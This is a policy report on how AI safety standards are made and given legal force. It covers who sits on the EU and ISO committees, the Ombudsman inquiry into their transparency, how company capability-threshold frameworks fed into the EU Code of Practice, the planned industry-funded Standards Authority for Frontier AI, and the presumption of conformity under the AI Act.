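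Some consumer advocates would prefer to keep certain questions out of the standards committees. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposed that EU law should define areas where standards may not support legislation, such as the definition of ethical values or fundamental rights. On this view, more seats for civil society would not be enough, because a technical committee is the wrong place to decide how much discrimination is acceptable in a hiring system. But the Commission has already asked CEN and CENELEC for standards that help to minimise risks to fundamental rights. An organisation that agrees with BEUC must therefore either help write standards it thinks should not exist or leave them to others. Most of the groups above have chosen to help write them.

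Organisations concerned with the risks of the most advanced AI began taking part in this work much more recently. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative had joined the US mirror committee by 2024. The INCITS project on frontier AI risks may suit such organisations better than JTC 21 does, because JTC 21's main task is to support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit. An expert on biological weapons has less to offer there than in the INCITS project, where such expertise would be central. Joining the project early would also let these organisations influence the first draft, which is easier than changing a finished one.

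### Governments and AI institutes

A government's control over its country's vote depends on the national body. ANSI, the US national body, is a private non-profit organisation in which federal agencies take part alongside companies. China's national body, the Standardization Administration of China, is a government agency. In the ITU, the members are governments.

The European Commission has no vote in JTC 21, but it may have more influence over the AI Act standards than any single country. Seven of its officials are registered as observers and counsellors, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They attend plenaries and working groups and explain what the law means, but they do not draft. The Commission's influence comes from its power to decide whether a finished standard will give companies a presumption of conformity. If an official warns a working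 group that a clause falls short of the Act, the experts have good reason to listen, since the Commission could otherwise refuse the whole document, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001.

National authorities seem to be less involved. The Commission says it has "strongly encouraged on multiple occasions" public authorities to join JTC 21, making the request through an EU committee on standards and a subgroup of the AI Board, where member states coordinate on the Act. The repeated requests suggest that few have joined. These authorities will have to enforce the Act, so they would be well placed to say whether an inspector could check a given requirement.

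Several governments have also set up institutes to test advanced AI models. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025, dropping the word "safety", and asked it to help industry develop voluntary standards and to represent American interests against foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome. CAISI could therefore bring expertise in testing frontier models to standards committees, but its mandate favors lighter requirements abroad. It has no vote in SC 42, where ANSI votes for the United States.

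China has become much more prominent in the international standards bodies. Chinese nationals led ISO from 2015 to 2017, the ITU from 2015 to 2022 and IEC from 2020 to 2022, and SC 42 held its first plenary in Beijing in April 2018. But the president of ISO does not draft AI standards, and China has one vote in SC 42, like any other participating member. A Huawei employee convened an SC 42 working group, which is better evidence of Chinese influence on AI standards than the leadership posts. Still, a Huawei employee may be acting for the company, for China or simply as an engineer, and the committee's records would not show which.

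### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

Secrecy makes it hard to trace what 5Rights or Microsoft has changed, and in 2025 it became the subject of a formal dispute. On 12 May, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. It also sent a legal paper arguing that standards work for EU law must follow the EU's principles of transparency and participation.

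On 16 July, before receiving an answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It called for the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make sure consultants disclose their clients, have minutes and working documents made public, and improve the balance of interests on the committees.

The Commission answered the request for documents on 28 August, three and a half months after receiving it. Its digital department wrote that CEN and CENELEC run the meetings and do not send it the agendas or minutes directly. It added that it had no documents showing whom the experts work for. The Commission later noted that Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked it to review this answer but did not.

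The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. Her letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contains 13 questions about the Commission's role, transparency and who takes part. Anjinho also asked to inspect several sets of documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations. One question concerned the Commission's statement to Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025 that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it". Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with recent case law, which requires the Commission to monitor the work in detail.

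In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process and check the results, but maintained that the standards bodies decide the technical content. It repeated that it had nothing to disclose about the experts' affiliations. The documents belong to CEN and CENELEC and are stored on their platform, where the member list gives only the national body that appointed each expert.

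This answer is more convincing for affiliations than for the rest. If the platform does not record employers, the Commission cannot look them up there, although it could ask for them. The answer is weaker for the working documents, because five officials from the AI Office unit, and a few from elsewhere in the Commission, can log in and read JTC 21's folders. Whether the Commission "holds" a document that its staff can open on another organisation's website is a question for lawyers, but its staff can find out what the document says.

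The Commission also argued that, even if it held the papers, it would have to refuse access because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The EU's highest court has found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. But a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and it had not yet cited any for the AI Act. The Commission concluded that there could be no such interest in drafts, minutes or agendas. It added that the public can comment during the enquiry, and that member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard once it has been cited.

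In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitors the work, but wrote that important issues remained. She pointed out that the court had ruled on finished standards and had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission had treated the absence of a ruling on these documents as settling the matter in its favour. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for documents about the process.

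Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviews their standards before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation. But Anjinho stressed that transparency matters in any procedure for designing measures that will play a key role in carrying out EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and suggested ways to do so.

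The Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission, but her decision gives little support to the Commission's view that transparency is an internal matter for CEN and CENELEC. She can only investigate EU institutions, so she could judge how the Commission supervises JTC 21 but not how JTC 21 treats the public. Her suggestions are also not binding. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore did not get the rule it wanted, which would have required experts to declare publicly whom they work for.

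The Commission has some leverage if it wants to act on the suggestions. It helps to fund the standards bodies, and its request for the AI standards already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved small firms and groups that represent society. It could ask for more in the next request. It also has a bill under way to change the EU's rules on standard-setting, which it proposed in October 2026, seven weeks before the decision. The Brussels Times reported that the changes were meant to speed up the work and increase smaller firms' participation.

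## How companies shape standards from outside the committees

Companies can also influence a standard before any committee meets. A committee needs a text to start from, and most of the available texts on the most advanced AI describe what developers already do. Once a practice has spread from one company to its competitors, an industry association and a regulator, a working group will find it hard to argue for something else.

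### From company policies to the EU Code of Practice

Capability thresholds with matching safeguards have probably spread more widely than any other company practice. A developer decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. It then tests the model for those abilities and promises not to go ahead until certain protections are in place.

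METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, promoted this idea in 2023. Anthropic became the first large developer to adopt it that September, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic modelled the policy's safety levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model reached the third level if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or showed early signs of autonomy. Anthropic promised not to deploy such a model if expert testers still found a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, and to pause training if its safety measures fell behind.

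Three months later, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical on cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release only models that rated medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing only those that rated high or lower. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with "critical capability levels", though its first version was vaguer about what the company would do when a model reached one.

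That same month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Most leading developers had now promised governments that they would follow an approach one company had adopted as internal policy eight months earlier.

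The Frontier Model Forum then described the practice in general terms. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023 to share safety research and agree on good practice, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's brief *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (November 2024) set out what a safety framework should contain, and its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) covered how to choose thresholds. Neither document set a common threshold for members to meet.

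Independent experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 of them as chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and more than 1,000 interested parties contributed. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text on 10 July 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory objected that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had far less direct access. Still, no company employee edited the text, and the chairs did not need the companies' agreement to finish it.

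| Document | Who sets the thresholds | What the developer does if safeguards fall short | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Anthropic | Pauses training or delays deployment | Anthropic and its board |
| OpenAI's framework, 2023 | OpenAI | Stops release or, at the top level, development | OpenAI's leadership and board |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company | In the extreme, does not develop or deploy | No designated body |
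| Frontier Model Forum reports, 2024–2025 | Each company | Follows its own framework | No designated body |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Each signatory, which must justify its choice | Does not proceed until the risk is acceptable | The AI Office |

The Code kept the basic idea of the company frameworks. Signatories define tiers for each serious risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. Because they choose the tiers themselves, two developers could set different limits for biological weapons risk and both comply.

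The Code made outside scrutiny much stricter. A signatory has to give the AI Office its framework and a report on each model, and allow a safety margin for uncertainty. It normally has to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find anyone qualified. It must also assess four risks, whatever its own framework covers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework in a revision three months before the Code appeared. That revision also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The Code's rule on when to proceed contains no such exception.

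The requirement became weaker in other respects. Anthropic's 2023 policy attached particular safeguards to a particular level, whereas the Code largely lets each signatory decide which safeguards are enough. The public may also see less. The companies in Seoul promised public transparency, but the Code requires them to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The list of risks also shrank, from six in the first draft to four in the final version, which no longer includes large-scale discrimination or the use of AI to automate AI research.

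Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories that August. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Meta had made the Seoul commitments and belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so it had already accepted thresholds that nobody outside the company would check. It objected to the Code as a whole, but it could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did.

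The companies therefore had a large but uneven influence on the Code. They supplied the structure, and the drafters added a supervisor that no company had written into its own policy. The Forum's reports probably did little to create the requirement, since the first came out in the same month as the Code's first draft and the second a few weeks before the final text. But the reports showed that the largest developers agreed on the approach, which would make it an easy starting point for a committee.

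### How outside documents enter ISO and IEC

Companies cannot submit texts to ISO or IEC themselves, so a framework like OpenAI's would have to go through another organisation. There are three main routes.

The slowest route is through an association with liaison status. An association with the fullest kind of liaison status can offer its own document as the first draft of a new standard, which the working group's experts can then rewrite. The Frontier Model Forum could try this if SC 42 accepted it as a liaison.

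The fast track lets a national body or a liaison organisation submit an existing standard directly for the enquiry vote, skipping the working draft and committee draft. The industry association Ecma used this route for Microsoft's Office Open XML.

JTC 1 also accepts publicly available specifications, which are technical documents that anyone can obtain on reasonable terms. (ISO uses the same name for a lesser kind of document of its own.) JTC 1 first approves an organisation as a submitter, after considering factors such as how open its procedures are and how it handles patents. The organisation can then submit specifications for national bodies to vote on as enquiry drafts. A Linux Foundation affiliate did this with SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, which became ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021. The rules for AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic have helped to develop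 at the Linux Foundation could in principle take the same path.

On both of the faster routes, countries first see the text when it is nearly finished. They can still comment on it and vote it down under the usual voting thresholds, but an expert who thinks it leaves out an important risk has missed the stage when adding it would have been easiest. That may not matter much for a file format. A standard for testing dangerous capabilities depends far more on judgements about which risks count and how much testing is enough, and an outside organisation would already have made those judgements.

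Standards can also draw on smaller pieces of outside work. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium whose founding members included Google, Meta and NVIDIA, develops open tests for AI systems. It took part in SC 42's October 2025 plenary in Sydney. Two SC 42 documents that had just reached the publication stage, ISO/IEC 42119-2 on testing AI systems and ISO/IEC 42119-3 on verifying and validating them, cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples of standardised testing.

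MLCommons was also contributing to ISO/IEC 42003, which will give organisations guidance on applying ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard that the Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act. It wants the guidance to treat benchmarks as tools for use throughout development and after release, instead of as one final check. A second project, ISO/IEC 42119-8, covers what makes a benchmark useful and how to assess generative AI, including by red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. MLCommons has its own safety benchmark, AILuminate, so it is helping to write the criteria by which others may judge its product.

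A standard that cites a benchmark as an example does not oblige anyone to use it, but a company that has to show an auditor how it tested a model will be tempted to pick a test that the standard names. MLCommons argues that citing open benchmarks helps small firms and universities, which can use them without paying licence fees, and this is an advantage over a test that one company owns. MLCommons also invites people to join its working group on AI risk, with "no need to navigate the formal ISO process". A developer's engineers can therefore help to design a benchmark there and later see it cited in an international standard without registering as ISO experts.

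### Plans for a supervised standards body

In 2026 the largest developers went further and began planning their own standards body. The idea came from a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July for an American body to set standards for frontier AI. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy describe the proposal in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published later that month. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Submission would be voluntary at first, then required for release in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

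Hassabis modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by them. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. Most brokers that deal with the public must belong to it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and reviews its penalties. Hassabis wanted the AI body to have federal oversight too, and a board of independent technical experts. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because testing on this scale requires scarce specialists and a great deal of computing power.

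The US administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan in mid-July, but President Trump had not yet seen it. Nobody had settled how to fund the regulator, which tests it would run or what the SEC would do.

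AI companies had practical reasons to like the plan. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily, and OpenAI had significantly changed one of its own models at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies considered these interventions excessive. A regulator with published rules would at least tell them in advance what they had to do, and the plan gave industry a larger role in setting those rules.

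The plan then stalled. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 adds in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed it. The White House reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

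### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed a standards body even before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

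李 lists four main tasks. SAFA would support third-party testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit independent auditors. The third task would continue the Frontier Model Forum's work, but with more authority if members agree to follow the specifications.

In September, the working group had still not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. Some members thought CAISI, the US government's testing institute, lacked the resources for everything that frontier models need, but nobody had worked out how to divide the work. SAFA would also define which models count as frontier models. The planners did not expect Meta or many developers of open models to face evaluation in the first round, though they could later if their models became capable enough. According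 to Stan, the reports did not set out any enforcement powers.

The candidates under discussion for senior posts suggest that the companies want people whom governments and safety researchers would trust. The candidates included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and, as possible scientific advisers, METR's founder Beth Barnes and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The working group had not yet approached some of them.

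| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The administration's plan | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | SEC | Federal government | SEC | None |
| Participation | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary, later a condition of US release | Not settled | Not settled |
| Funding | Member firms | Mostly industry | Not settled | The AI companies |
| Enforcement | Fines and expulsion | Eventually, no US release without review | Not settled | Not settled |

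Five days after the report on SAFA, a larger group of companies signed a separate agreement. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists the signatories as the chief executives of NVIDIA, Google, Meta and Anthropic, along with Elon Musk and OpenAI's president. The accord recommends internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It is voluntary, but *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other".

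The signatories will also meet regularly to set "standards and best practices", which overlaps with SAFA's purpose. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had opposed the supervised regulator, will have representatives at these meetings. If the two groups produce different rules, a company could choose the easier ones and still truthfully say it follows an industry standard.

In October, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) still described the companies as building SAFA. Austin thought SAFA was unlikely to get a government supervisor because Congress was deadlocked and the administration resisted slowing AI down.

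### Arguments for and against the industry body

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues for delegating oversight to private experts in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He says that the government knows less about AI than developers do, that its procedures are too slow for the technology or treat companies arbitrarily, and that its institutions are poorly suited to the large investments that safety testing needs. The argument about speed is particularly strong against formal standards bodies, because ISO and IEC allow 36 months just to reach the final vote, and by then the models that prompted a standard may be several generations old.

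Shared rules would also make it easier for developers to delay a model for extra tests. Under its own framework alone, a developer that waits may lose customers to one that does not, which is presumably why OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements. A shared rule removes much of that risk, but only for the companies it covers. With Meta and many open-model developers outside the first round, SAFA's members would still face competitors that had not agreed to wait.

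Frazier himself thinks this case is incomplete, because audited self-regulation has failed repeatedly and faces constitutional barriers. American courts limit how far the government can hand public power to private bodies. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A purely voluntary SAFA would largely avoid this problem, since it would exercise no government power. But then it could not stop a company from releasing a model, and a member that disliked a ruling could leave.

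Funding is another concern. The Council on Foreign Relations paper compares industry-funded testing to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid agencies to rate the securities they issued. It proposes separating three jobs in both structure and funding: defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, building the testing tools, and carrying out the evaluations. Under this proposal, companies could pay for shared tools, perhaps through MLCommons, but no industry money would go into defining the requirements. SAFA, as reported, would instead have the companies fund the body that writes their standards.

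They also want evaluators to have guaranteed access to models. Today each company decides whether to grant access to each release, under a non-disclosure agreement, so an evaluator who criticises one model too sharply may be denied access to the next. SAFA could fix this by requiring companies to give evaluators access as a condition of membership, which would be one of the more useful things it could do without legal powers. But early access to several companies' best models would also make SAFA a target for spies.

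Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader …* (2026) that such bodies can be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. He is wary of rules that lock in a few established companies at the public's expense. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere competes with them, so Gomez has an interest in saying so. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would decide which models need evaluation and which auditors may do it, and Google can absorb a costly requirement more easily than Cohere can.

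Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and AI companies had called it the biggest obstacle to cooperating on safety. Austin reads the White House accord, which approves of meetings to set safety standards, as something like an informal waiver that the government could withdraw. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, revealed an investigation into several signatories the morning after they signed. President Trump had also threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. A SAFA rule that delayed releases would therefore carry a legal risk that a rule about paperwork would not, and this alone could push the companies towards weaker requirements.

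Critics can also point to a 1996 SEC finding that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had failed to investigate and enforce some of its rules properly, and that Nasdaq dealers had undue influence over it. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), the SEC imposed 14 undertakings, including substantial representation for people from outside the industry. Public members still outnumber industry members on FINRA's board.

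On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let it reverse that balance. Industry members would outnumber public members by one or two seats, and public members would hold roughly 42% to 47% of the two groups' combined seats. FINRA argues that the SEC would still oversee it, and that its predecessor removed the conflict of interest behind the 1996 case by selling Nasdaq in 2006. FINRA may be right about Nasdaq, but the firms it regulates would gain control of its board thirty years after their influence caused a scandal. The proposal suggests that a rule may not last even if it looks permanent when a body is founded.

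The 1996 case is a much stronger argument against SAFA in its reported form than against self-regulation in general. The SEC noticed the 1996 failure and corrected it, but if SAFA's members neglected their own rules, no agency would have the job of finding out or the power to change its board.

### From a US industry body to international standards

A document that SAFA wrote for three American companies could reach SC 42 by several routes. The easiest is probably the INCITS project on frontier AI risks. Employees of SAFA's members could submit its rules on testing or incident reports there as a draft, which the United States could later propose internationally. SAFA could also seek a liaison with SC 42 if it were a not-for-profit organisation, or apply to JTC 1 to submit its specifications directly. In each case, SAFA would have an advantage because its text would be finished and the leading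 developers would already follow it.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations piece, allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would probably be reluctant to let an American, industry-funded body decide international standards. Frazier thinks that an independent system might be more acceptable abroad than one run solely by the US government. Both may be true, since a government that distrusts Washington has no particular reason to trust an American company such as Google. In SC 42, the reluctant countries could vote together against the draft.

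OpenAI has been asking political leaders for global standards. At the G7 summit in June 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an international forum, potentially led by the United States, to set standards for advanced models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reported that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said afterwards that countries and AI companies were "coalescing" around the idea. This is OpenAI's account, and it does not commit any government.

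In a speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September, Altman said OpenAI would slow down and asked for common standards for the most advanced AI, within and between countries. According to Stan, OpenAI also wants the US government to lead on worldwide standards for self-improving AI systems. The day before Altman's speech, 21 countries and the EU had called for international oversight of frontier AI, so there is some political demand for common rules.

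Who would write the standards matters as much as whether they exist. The United States has one vote in SC 42, and OpenAI has none. A new forum under American leadership could give both much more influence, especially if it brought companies and governments together, as the G7 discussion did, to draft the rules. It could also move much faster than ISO and include people who understand the most advanced models. But it would need its own rules on who may object and how objections are handled, whereas OpenAI's public proposals have focused on the need for standards and on who should lead.

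## How a voluntary standard becomes a safety requirement

Standards adopted by SC 42 or JTC 21 are voluntary, but they gain force when someone with power over a company, such as a legislature, customer, insurer or judge, refers to them. That force varies widely. In the EU, following certain standards shifts the burden of proof onto the regulator, while in an American negligence case it gives the company only a piece of evidence.

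### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

Since 1985 the EU has limited many of its product laws to essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. The AI Act follows this model. Article 15, for example, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", but does not specify a figure or a test.

The process starts when the European Commission sends the standards bodies a request. It sent CEN and CENELEC the first one for AI in 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced it in 2025 with a version that matches the final law. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the standards lists ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. JTC 21 then drafts the standards. Each standard the Commission accepts will have an annex linking the Act's requirements to particular clauses.

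After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the European Commission checks it against the Act and the request. It used to rely on outside consultants for this, but it is using its own staff for the AI standards. The Commission told the Ombudsman that about a dozen officials reviewed every draft in February 2025, partly as practice. If the Commission is satisfied with a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Only this step, known as citation, gives the standard its special legal effect.

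EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the only AI standard known to have got this far. Its public enquiry closed in January 2026, and national bodies had approved the text in a formal vote by 10 July, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of July. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, dates its legal effect from 14 October, following a Commission decision in the Official Journal. It took almost nine months to get from the end of public comment to legal effect.

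### What the presumption of conformity is worth

Article 40 of the European Union's AI Act requires regulators to presume that a system which conforms to a cited standard also meets the Act's requirements, "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". Suppose an inspector doubts whether a company has properly managed the risks of its hiring tool. If no standard exists, the company has to show that its own method satisfies the Act. But if the company followed a cited standard on risk management, the inspector can still challenge the tool only by proving that it falls short, which takes evidence and expertise that a small national authority may not have.

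Applying standards also lets some companies avoid an outside inspection. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems can assess themselves under the Act whether or not they apply standards, but a provider of a biometric system can do so only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. A similar rule covers AI built into products such as medical devices. If the product law lets a manufacturer skip the outside check by following standards, the manufacturer must also have applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. EN 18286 alone does not meet this condition.

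The presumption covers only the duties that the standard deals with, and a regulator can rebut it. For high-risk systems, Article 40 grants the presumption for Section 2 of the relevant chapter, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Section 3. The Commission presumably thinks that the presumption applies to EN 18286, since it cited the standard, and a 2026 amendment refers to a presumption for both sections. But a company that relied on EN 18286 in court might have to argue that the presumption applies.

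More seriously for safety, the Commission's check may not catch a weak standard. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that follows the correct procedure and matches the law. If the law requires only "appropriate" accuracy, a standard that lets each provider pick its own figure could arguably match it.

### The James Elliott and Public.Resource.Org rulings

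The legal status of harmonised standards comes partly from a dispute over crushed stone. James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, sued Irish Asphalt over stone it had bought for a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building. The Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the EU court could interpret the harmonised standard for this kind of stone, given that a private organisation had written it.

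In October 2016 the Court ruled that it could. A harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal publishes its reference, because the Commission requests it and supervises the work, and EU legislation gives it legal effects. The Commission responded by revising its template for requests and writing guidance for the officials who check standards. It also moved the references from the Official Journal's information series to its legislation series.

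In the same ruling, the Court held that the presumption did not bind an Irish judge deciding, under ordinary sales law, whether the stone was fit for its purpose. A customer who sues an AI company for breach of contract could therefore win even if the product met every cited standard.

Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal documents online, built on this ruling. Together with an Irish group, Right to Know, it asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused, because national standards bodies sell these documents and disclosure would harm their copyright. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment in March 2024. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people need to be able to read the law that applies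 to them. It did not decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards.

This ruling has applied to EN 18286 since October 2026, so anyone should now be able to get the text from the Commission for free. The ruling does not clearly cover drafts, so the public may not be able to read an AI standard while it can still be changed.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

All ten subjects in the Commission's request concern high-risk systems. A frontier developer's models come under a different chapter of the Act, which places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

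Harmonised standards could cover these duties too, but Article 40 tells the Commission to request them only "as applicable", and there is no sign that it has done so. For now the Code of Practice takes their place. The two kinds of document do not have the same legal effect:

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | Harmonised standards, so far EN 18286 | The Code of Practice |
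| What a company gains by following it | Presumption of conformity | A recognised way to show compliance, without a presumption |
| What a company must do otherwise | Show that its own methods meet the Act | Show "alternative adequate means of compliance" |
| When the duties apply | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Since August 2025 |

The rule for models with systemic risk is in the European Union's *Article 55*. Article 53 contains a similar rule for the lighter duties of all general-purpose models, such as documentation and copyright. In the recitals to its amendments, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and confirms that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". If the AI Office doubts a signatory's tests, the signatory must still show that they were good enough. Signing helps in other ways, because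 the AI Office has a familiar document to check against and must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

Those fines have been possible since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect, as the law firm Cooley notes. They can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that refused to sign the Code, such as Meta, faces the same fines and has to show the AI Office by other means that it complies.

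The Act, as adopted in 2024, also let the Commission strengthen the Code by formally approving it and giving it "general validity" across the EU. It was never clear how far this would have bound a company that had not signed the Code, and the 2026 amendments removed the power.

Article 55 also allows developers to rely on the Code only "until a harmonised standard is published". If the Commission requested a standard for the same duties, a consensus committee would replace the independent experts' text with its own. Once cited, the standard would carry the presumption of conformity that the Code lacks, even if its requirements were weaker than the Code's. The Commission could prevent this by refusing to cite the standard, or by not requesting one.

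Outside standards can also affect the duties directly. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act does not say who must standardise them, so a developer could cite an SC 42 document on testing or an MLCommons benchmark. The AI Office would still have to agree that the document or benchmark reflects the state of the art.

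### How late standards delayed the law

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI built into products. When it became clear that the standards would not be ready, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to change the dates. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that the rules would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were available, or twelve months after for AI in products. If none became available, the rules would still have applied from December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in products.

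Industry groups disagreed about how to set the date when the rules would take effect. Two telecoms associations wanted it to be a year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, preferred fixed dates and suggested the two backstops. Consumer and civil society groups opposed the delay.

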